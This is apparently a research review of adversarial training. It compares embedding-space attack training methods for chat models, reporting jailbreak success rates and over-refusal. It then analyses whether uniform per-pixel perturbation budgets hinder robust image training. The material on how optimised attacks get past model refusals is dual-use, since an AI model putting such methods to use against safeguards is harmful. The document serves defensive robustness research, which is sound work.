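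A per-token limit allows a larger total perturbation for longer prompts. At 0.1 per token, a 100-token prompt can have a total perturbation of length 1, five times that of the four-token prompt. A fixed limit for the whole sequence leaves less for each token as the prompt grows.

The sign step fits an L2 limit poorly. If the derivatives are normally distributed, it raises the loss about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same length. It also moves every token equally far before projection, even if one token's gradient is many times larger than another's.

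Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in the model's hidden layers. A radius there has even less connection to text, and the same radius can mean a large change in one layer and a small one in another, depending on the size of the activations. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early version from 2024 that did not target a particular harmful answer. It sometimes helped models forget triggers planted in their training data.

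### Whether a larger radius helps

The evidence on radius is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that a larger radius increases robustness and reduces usefulness. An appendix reports the opposite, with robustness falling and a knowledge score rising from 0 to about 0.39 as the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1.

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason to expect more robustness. They study a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear operations, which learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Their bound on its error under attack has the form

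$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Here ε is the training radius in the embedding space, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions. The attacker changes M of the N examples by up to ρ each. A larger ε lowers the first term if everything else stays the same. But training can also change the singular values, and the second term is constant. Fu and Wang used a radius of 0.05 in all their language-model experiments, so those experiments don't test the prediction.

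### The cost compared with text attacks

Embedding attacks are attractive mainly because they take little compute. Searching for harmful text means testing many token combinations, while an embedding attack needs only gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their methods with R2D2, which trains on optimised text strings.

| | R2D2 | Continuous training | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
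| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation is for CAPO. The totals for continuous training imply a reduction of about 708 times. Much of that reduction comes from smaller batches and fewer updates, since the attack on each example takes only 128.5 times less computation.

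Taking one attack step instead of ten would save more computation. In a preliminary test with CAPO on Gemma-2B, one-step training cut the success rate of optimised strings from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for ten steps, but it reduced usefulness slightly more. The test covered only one model and one attack, so it can't rule out the sudden collapse seen in single-step training on images.

### Usefulness and refusals

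Robustness figures should be reported with a test of ordinary behaviour, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly robust but useless. Multiple-choice tests can miss excessive refusal because researchers often run them without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 general-knowledge questions, the original Zephyr-7B refused none, the continuously trained version refused 217, and the R2D2 version refused 308. They also found that the R2D2 model refused harmless requests phrased as commands, such as a request for a story, because the harmful training requests had the same grammar.

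*MixAT* (2025) combines text and embedding attacks by rephrasing a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the new wording. The next table gives results for Zephyr-7B. The second column is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. The last column covers harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | At least one attack works | Simple harmless requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
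|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 30% | 33.6% |
| Continuous | 67.5% | 95% | 50.0% |
| Latent, KL version | 97.5% | 95% | 93.2% |
| Latent, SFT version | 52.5% | 45% | 38.4% |
| Rephrased requests only | 77.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 15% | 97.5% | 74.0% |

MixAT is much more robust than continuous training and refuses fewer lookalikes. Centring the allowed region on a realistic attack apparently helps more than relying on small perturbations of the original request. On Llama-3-8B, however, MixAT answered fewer lookalikes than continuous training did (40.0% versus 48.4%).

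The latent results depend heavily on the version. One version kept Zephyr helpful but barely protected it. The other blocked more attacks, but the model scored 22.9% on a four-choice knowledge test, where guessing would be expected to score 25%. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a published model trained with the KL version and on 67.5% of requests to a retrained copy, so the training settings may matter as much as the method.

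Fu and Wang measured usefulness by using a language model to compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. They also tested a modified method that penalises differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix. Each cell in the table gives results for the original model, continuous training and the modified method, in that order.

| Model | Preferred over the reference | Success of optimised strings |
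|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% | 41.8% / 18.0% / 16.0% |

Continuous training lowered usefulness on every model, by 14 to 75 points. The modified method recovered much of the loss on Vicuna but lost another 16 points on Llama-3.1. It also used a weight of 0.1 on the adversarial loss instead of 0.5, which could explain the recovery without the penalty. Changing the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect. A run with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the effect of the weight from that of the penalty.

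WARDEN gives harder examples more weight in the loss without changing the perturbation limits. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) weight each example in proportion to $e^{L/\tau}$, where L is the example's loss and a smaller τ favours hard examples more strongly. For losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.4, the hardest example gets 79% of the weight at τ = 1 and 43% at τ = 5. The method adjusts τ during training.

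On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average attack success rate of CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr-7B, it reduced attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The model's general-knowledge score fell by less than two points, so measuring only that score would have missed the damage. These tests used 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so each request counted for 2.5 percentage points in a single test.

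Most of this work concerns models that generate text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that researchers had not studied PGD for the robustness of models that score text, including search rankers and the reward models used to train chatbots.

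## Does uniform allocation make robust training harder?

Methods that lower the limit on some pixels rest on the idea that equal limits make robust training harder than it needs to be. "Harder" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

- Lower clean accuracy: at the same robust accuracy, the network misclassifies more unchanged images.
- More data: the network needs more training examples before its robust accuracy carries over to new images.
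- More computation or less stability: training needs more attack steps or epochs, or it collapses.
- A larger model: small networks can't learn the task, although they could under other limits.

Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training in all four ways. The claim that equal limits make it harder is narrower, because testing it requires comparing them with unequal limits that allow about as much perturbation.

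### How small changes add up

The best argument for the claim starts from the number of coordinates. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, consider a single neuron connected to all d coordinates of an image. The usual way to initialise a network gives each weight a variance of 1/d, which keeps the spread of the neuron's output the same for any d. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. An L-infinity attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight and changes the output by

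$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt d$$

Goodfellow and colleagues predicted growth in proportion to d because they kept the size of the weights fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth also holds for deep networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture, though their theorems don't cover residual networks.

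The next table works out the change in the neuron's output when the weights follow a bell curve.

| Image | Coordinates | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | Random changes of ±8/255 (typical) | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 9.71 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

When the image grows from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet size, an attack with a fixed limit on every pixel becomes seven times as strong, while an attack with a fixed L2 radius stays equally strong. This suggests that equal per-pixel limits are a poor choice for large images.

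But the two columns differ in size as well as shape. A limit of 8/255 on every coordinate allows a Euclidean length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, while the L2 radius stays at 0.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the radius for each norm grow with the image, as $\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, so that the typical change per pixel stays the same. The best single step raises the loss by the radius times the dual norm of the gradient, and at initialisation that dual norm grows as $d^{1/q-1/2}$. Multiplying the two gives

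$$d^{1/p}\cdot d^{1/q-1/2}=\sqrt d$$

for every p, because 1/p + 1/q = 1. The growth therefore comes from the size of the weights and the size of the change per pixel, and it is the same under L2 as under L-infinity.

A budget map doesn't remove the growth either. If the map is unrelated to the weights, lowering half the limits from 8/255 to 7/255 multiplies the attack's effect by about 15/16, regardless of image size. To cancel the growth, all the limits would have to shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

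### What training does to the growth

The theorems describe networks before training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained some. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained convolutional networks on each size with PGD at several strengths. With weak adversarial training, the sum of the absolute derivatives still grew with √d. As adversarial training got stronger, this growth slowed and eventually disappeared. The networks could reach nearly the same combinations of clean accuracy and vulnerability at every image size.

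A linear classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose enlarging the image turns each pixel into k copies. A classifier that divides the pixel's weight w equally among the copies gives the same answers as before, and an L-infinity attacker can still change its score only by ε · k · |w|/k = ε|w|. Randomly initialised weights don't average the copies this way, so their absolute values add up to about √k times as much. The robust solution exists at every size, and PGD training seems to find something close to it.

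Copied pixels contain no new information, so this is an easy case. The result on real high-resolution photographs was even less favourable to the dimension argument. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels. PGD training on the full-size pictures gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability than training on shrunken copies, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from the extra coordinates.

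These tests used a radius of 0.2/255 (0.08% of the pixel range), about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. The loss is nearly linear at so small a radius, so the results may not hold at 8/255. The same limitation applies to another of their comparisons, at 1.3/255 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where training against L-infinity and L2 attacks gave almost identical trade-offs once the radii had been rescaled. This is some evidence that the shape of the allowed set matters less than its size.

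### Sample complexity and the norm

Robust accuracy carries over poorly from training images to test images. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, cite a residual network that correctly classified about 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of attacked test images. They asked how this gap should depend on the number of coordinates.

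Their tool, Rademacher complexity, measures how well a family of classifiers can match random labels on the training inputs. A family that can match almost anything may fit the training data without learning a rule that holds elsewhere, so lower complexity guarantees a smaller gap. For linear classifiers whose weights have a p-norm of at most W, trained on n examples, an L-infinity attack of radius ε adds at most

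$$\frac{\varepsilon\,W\,d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

to the complexity. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches up to a constant, so the growth with d is real and doesn't come from a loose proof.

If W limits the Euclidean length of the weights (p = 2), the added term is proportional to √(d/n). To keep it constant, n must grow in proportion to d, so ImageNet-sized images require 49 times as many examples as CIFAR-10. If W limits the sum of the absolute weights (p = 1), the factor $d^{1/q}$ is 1 and the term doesn't depend on d. Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that contains the same √(d/n) for deep networks with limits on the spectral norms of their weight matrices, which cap how much each layer can stretch its input.

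Other theoretical results are mixed. Yin and colleagues describe a result by Schmidt and colleagues on separating two spherical clouds of points, where ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs a number proportional to √d. They also cite Cullina and colleagues, who found that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. VC dimension is an older measure that usually depends on the number of parameters rather than their size, and it often gives weaker guarantees.

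The ordinary part of the complexity also grows with √d for images, because it depends on the length of the input vectors. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, an image has length 0.5√d, and the longest L-infinity perturbation has length ε√d. At ε = 8/255, the perturbation is about 6% as long as the image, regardless of image size. These formulas leave out constants, but they give no reason to expect the added attack term to dominate as images grow.

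The same derivation gives a bound for a budget map, with the q-norm of the list of limits, $(\sum_i\varepsilon_i^q)^{1/q}$, in place of $\varepsilon d^{1/q}$. For p = 2, a map with half its coordinates at 7/255 and half at 8/255 is equivalent to a uniform limit of 7.52/255, slightly above the map's mean of 7.5/255. Equal limits give the lowest value for a given mean whatever q is (for q = 1, all maps with that mean tie). The bound is therefore a reason to lower the limits, but not to make them unequal. However, it applies to the worst classifier in the family, so it doesn't account for which pixels matter.

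With Euclidean limits on the weights, the added term is proportional to the Euclidean length of the longest allowed perturbation. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, that length is 1.74 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Because of this difference alone, L-infinity would need 12 times as many examples to match the L2 term. Ranking norms by this length isn't reliable for L1. Moving twelve coordinates from black to white uses up the usual L1 radius and gives a perturbation of length about 3.5, yet the small network that Croce and Hein trained for L1 was more accurate under its own attack than the one they trained for L-infinity.

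### The optimiser's own preferences

Many different sets of weights can classify all the training examples correctly, and the optimiser's implicit bias determines which of them training finds. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) showed that this bias can account for part of the extra data that robust training needs.

Their main theorem covers linear classifiers on data that some linear rule can separate robustly. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the robust classifier whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest derivative at each step, approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In general, an optimiser associated with the norm r, trained against perturbations whose dual norm is p\*, approaches the solution of

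$$\min_w\ \|w\|_r+\lambda\,\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{with}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{for every example}$$

where λ grows with the radius. For gradient descent and L-infinity attacks, the first term is the Euclidean length of the weights and the second is the sum of their absolute values. The optimiser and the threat model then favour different solutions.

The better preference depends on the data. Suppose there are 3,072 coordinates, and the correct weights and every example each have ten nonzero entries of size 1. The table evaluates Tsilivis and colleagues' upper bounds on robust test error for this case, leaving out a factor and an added term that both columns share.

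| L-infinity radius | Smallest sum of absolute weights | Smallest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| 0.2 | 43.8 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 | 46.8 | 97.6 |

Gradient descent has the better bound on clean data, but under attack its disadvantage grows with the radius because the attack term in its bound includes √d. If the correct weights are spread over all coordinates and each example has few nonzero entries, gradient descent's preference for a small Euclidean norm gives the better bound even under attack. A small sum of absolute weights is therefore not always the right goal for L-infinity training.

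In simulations with dense weights and dense examples, the two optimisers generalised about equally well without an attack. Under L-infinity training with few examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. Gradient descent did much better when Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, $u_+^2-u_-^2$. The classifier can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent then favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum.

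All of these runs used equal perturbation limits. Some of the extra data needed under equal limits therefore comes from a mismatch between the optimiser and the norm, and changing the optimiser can remove that need without changing the limits.

The results for neural networks are less consistent. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which changes every network weight by the same amount (and is unrelated to the sign step on the image). They trained one-hidden-layer networks to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart at a radius of 0.2. Robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent, although both optimisers reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. With convolutional networks, gradient descent was better, and its lead grew with a larger radius or fewer examples. The optimiser clearly matters, but nobody can yet tell from the norm which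 one to use for a deep network.

This theory also gives the best argument for unequal limits. With a budget map, the attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by $\sum_i\varepsilon_i|w_i|$, so each limit $\varepsilon_i$ acts as a penalty on its own weight. If we know which coordinates are trustworthy, we can lower their limits and let training rely on them more. This is useful if the attacker can't change those coordinates much, but otherwise it encourages the network to rely on coordinates that the attacker can change.

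### Weak pixels with unreliable signs

The smallest derivatives are the most likely to change sign during a step. Suppose the derivatives follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A coordinate with a derivative of 0.1 then changes sign 42% of the time, while one with a derivative of 1 does so 2% of the time. On this view, much of the effort in training with equal limits goes to noise.

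The weakest half of the coordinates account for about 20% of the linearised rise in loss, so wrong signs there weaken the attack only a little. Lowering their limit from 8/255 to 7/255 still moves each coordinate in the same, possibly wrong, direction, but only seven-eighths as far. PGD and ZeroGrad address the unreliable signs directly and keep the limits equal.

Unreliable gradient signs are therefore a problem with the step rule. They matter most in single-step training, which can collapse. But N-FGSM avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 while defending against the same equal per-pixel limits as FGSM and using no more gradient computations, so equal limits alone can't cause the collapse.

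### Whether the background needs defending

Defending a patch of sky as strongly as the bird in front of it isn't necessarily wasteful. If the network ignores the sky, its derivatives with respect to those pixels are zero, and the limit there makes no difference. If the network uses the sky as evidence, an attacker can change the sky to mislead it, so the limit matters as much there as on the bird.

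Lowering the perturbation limit on the background can make a network rely on it more. Suppose a classifier receives one number for the object and one for the background. Both are equally noisy, and for the correct class the object number averages 1.0 and the background number averages 0.5. The best linear classifier weights the two numbers in proportion to their averages, and an attack lowers each average by the limit on that number.

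| Limits on object and background | Averages after the attack | Weight on object relative to background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 1.75 |

Equal perturbation limits hurt the weaker evidence, here the background, more than the stronger evidence, so the classifier relies more on the object. The lower background limit reverses this shift. If the background were the stronger evidence, equal limits would make the classifier rely more on the background.

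Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on distribution robustness, found this dependence in a more general setting. They modelled data like Waterbirds, where most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on the exceptions. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the training data against it, and trained a second classifier on the result. L-infinity perturbations made the second classifier rely more on the true feature when that feature was easier to separate than the background, and less when it was harder. When the link between bird and background was only moderately strong, the perturbations reduced reliance on the background across a wide range of conditions. The experiments used synthetic data, though recomputing the perturbations at every training step gave consistent results.

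Zhang and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. Their method, PART, lowers the limit on less important pixels. In the heatmaps they show, networks trained with PART respond more to the object, such as a horse, than networks trained with equal limits do. But these pictures are selected, and PART uses GradCAM, the technique that produces the heatmaps, to set the limits during training. Accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds would be a better test.

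### Why a smaller allowed set proves little

Under an L-infinity limit, pixels don't share a budget, so a lower limit on the sky frees nothing for the attack on the bird.

There is still some competition, but it is in the network's parameters. One set of weights has to cope with the attack on every pixel, and defending the sky can change what the network learns about the bird. Lower limits on the sky could therefore help. The difficulty is that lower limits almost anywhere would be expected to make training easier. If the set S′ lies inside the set S, then

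$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\max_{\delta\in S'}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \min_\theta\ \mathbb E\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

For any network, the worst perturbation in the smaller set can't raise the loss more than the worst one in the larger set, so the lowest achievable training loss can't be higher with the smaller set. This holds whether the map lowers the limits on unimportant pixels, important pixels or random ones. In experiments, clean accuracy usually rises too when the limits fall, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this because it applies only to training loss.

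In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, a gain from lowering the average limit can look like a gain from where the limits are placed. Training with a limit of 0.2 everywhere favours the strong coordinate and gives 90% clean accuracy. Lowering the limit on the weak coordinates to 0.1, while keeping 0.2 on the strong one, makes training switch to the weak coordinates and raises clean accuracy to 99.9%. However, a uniform limit at the mean of these limits, 0.101, produces the same classifier, and so does shuffling them so that the single limit of 0.2 falls on a random weak coordinate.

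Against an attacker who can still change every coordinate by 0.2, the new classifier is 84.1% accurate, compared with 90% for the old one. Training under a map doesn't restrict the attacker at test time, although in applications such as malware the map can describe real limits on the attacker.

### Separating shape from size

Comparing two sets with the same mean limit is fairer, because neither contains the other. For example, a map that gives half the pixels a limit of 8/255 and the other half 7/255 is matched with a uniform limit of 7.5/255. Five training runs then separate the explanations. The last column gives the uniform limit at which a single step would raise the loss by the same amount, assuming that the derivatives follow a bell curve and that "important" pixels are those with larger derivatives.

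| Training run | Limits, in units of 1/255 | Mean | Equivalent uniform limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full uniform | 8 everywhere | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Matched uniform | 7.5 everywhere | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Map | 8 on the important half, 7 on the rest | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Shuffled map | 8 on a random half, 7 on the rest | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Inverted map | 7 on the important half, 8 on the rest | 7.5 | 7.2 |

The map and the uniform limit have the same mean, but their attacks differ in strength, as the last column shows. If the map gives higher robust accuracy, the reason may simply be that the attack used in training was stronger. Extra uniform runs at 7.2/255 and 7.8/255 would trace the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy for equal limits. The map improves on equal limits only if its result lies above that curve.

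Several details could spoil the experiment:

- The map should lower exactly half the pixels. With 70% of them at 7/255 the mean is 7.3/255, but inverting the map raises it to 7.7/255.
- The attack should clip each coordinate to its own limit. Multiplying the perturbation by a mask after every step, as PART's formula does, can weaken it further.
- Shuffling single pixels breaks up the smooth regions in the map as well as moving them. Giving each image another image's map keeps the regions smooth, although it also keeps any tendency for objects to be in the middle.
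- All five runs should share the same schedule, including any initial epochs with equal limits.

Every network should then be tested with AutoAttack twice, once with a limit of 8/255 on every pixel and once with the map's limits. The second test needs a small change to the software, which is to divide each coordinate by its limit so that the map becomes an ordinary L-infinity constraint with a radius of 1. The test maps should come from one separate network, because otherwise the test would differ for each trained network.

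| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The map, its shuffled and inverted versions and the matched uniform limit all perform alike | Only the size of the budget matters |
| The map lies above the uniform curve and its shuffled version doesn't | Placement helps, and larger limits belong on important pixels |
| The map and its shuffled version both lie above the curve | Unequal limits help wherever they fall |
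| Only the inverted map lies above the curve | Training should spare the important pixels |
| The map leads only when the test uses the map's limits | The network has specialised in an easier threat model |

The differences will probably be small. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy at 8/255, or about one point for each 1/255. At that rate, a difference of 0.3/255 in equivalent strength would change clean accuracy by about 0.3 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.2 points, detecting this change reliably takes about seven seeds for each of the five arms. At Zhang and colleagues' training speeds, those 35 runs would take about 63 hours on two A100 GPUs, not counting the tests. Lowering half the limits to 4/255 instead of 7/255 would make the contrast easier to detect. The mean limit would be 6/255, and the equivalent uniform limits would be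 about 7.2/255 for the map and 4.8/255 for its inverse.

### Which of these controls exist

The table lists the closest comparisons from the work on unequal limits. Only the first three rows concern training with limits that vary by pixel.

| Study | Equal limits of the same average size | Random map | Inverted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, four-region pilot | no | no | low limit moved to another region |
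| Zhang and colleagues, PART | no | no | no |
| Redgrave and Czajka | no | no | no |
| Erdemir and colleagues, feature data | yes, by average length | no | no |
| Balaji and colleagues, radius per image | uniform radii up to 8/255 only | no | no |
| Shirian and Vadaei, attack only | yes | yes | yes |

Redgrave and Czajka trained networks with both PART and their own opposite map, but the two differ too much in size to serve as inverses. Balaji and colleagues' average radius settled near 11/255, larger than any radius in their uniform runs. A uniform run at 11/255 would normally have lower clean accuracy than those runs, so its absence is unlikely to explain their gain in clean accuracy, but it could affect the comparison of robust accuracy.

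Erdemir and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison in training. Unequal limits usually did better than uniform ones, but the experiments used feature data rather than images. Shirian and Vadaei's controls concern an attacker with a shared budget.

### The claim under each meaning

It is plausible but unproven that uniform allocation lowers clean accuracy. PART raised clean accuracy with little change in robustness, including when Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD with the minimum-margin attack in training. In that test, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.76% to 83.55%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 42%. If each 1/255 of budget lowers clean accuracy by one point, a uniform cut to 7.5/255 would add about half a point, less than PART gained. But Zhang and colleagues' baseline has lower clean accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, so it probably loses more with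 each 1/255, and a uniform cut might recover more. The estimate is too rough to show whether the placement of the budget contributed to PART's gain.

The theory suggests that L-infinity robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy, and that the number needed can grow with the number of coordinates. But its bounds favour equal limits over unequal ones with the same mean. Unequal limits could still reduce the data needed if they correctly reflected which pixels to trust. Running the five arms on 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 training images would test this. If a map reduces the data needed, its advantage over the matched uniform limit should be largest on the smallest set.

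The evidence on computation goes against the claim. PART is slower than standard training because it has to compute the maps, and raising the number of attack steps from 10 to 60 only moved its AutoAttack accuracy from 41.74% to 41.91%. A map might help more in single-step training, where instability is a real problem, but shorter perturbations also prevent collapse there, so testing this would require the same matched control.

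There is the least evidence on whether equal limits require a larger model. Redgrave and Czajka's map raised robust accuracy at 8/255 on their small CIFAR-10 network and lowered it on their wide one, more likely because the small network had a weak baseline than because equal limits require a larger model. Mądry and colleagues' very small networks failed to learn under a strong attack, but nobody showed that they would have learned under unequal limits of the same average size. Training the five arms at several network widths would answer the question by finding the smallest network that reaches a given robust accuracy under each set of limits.
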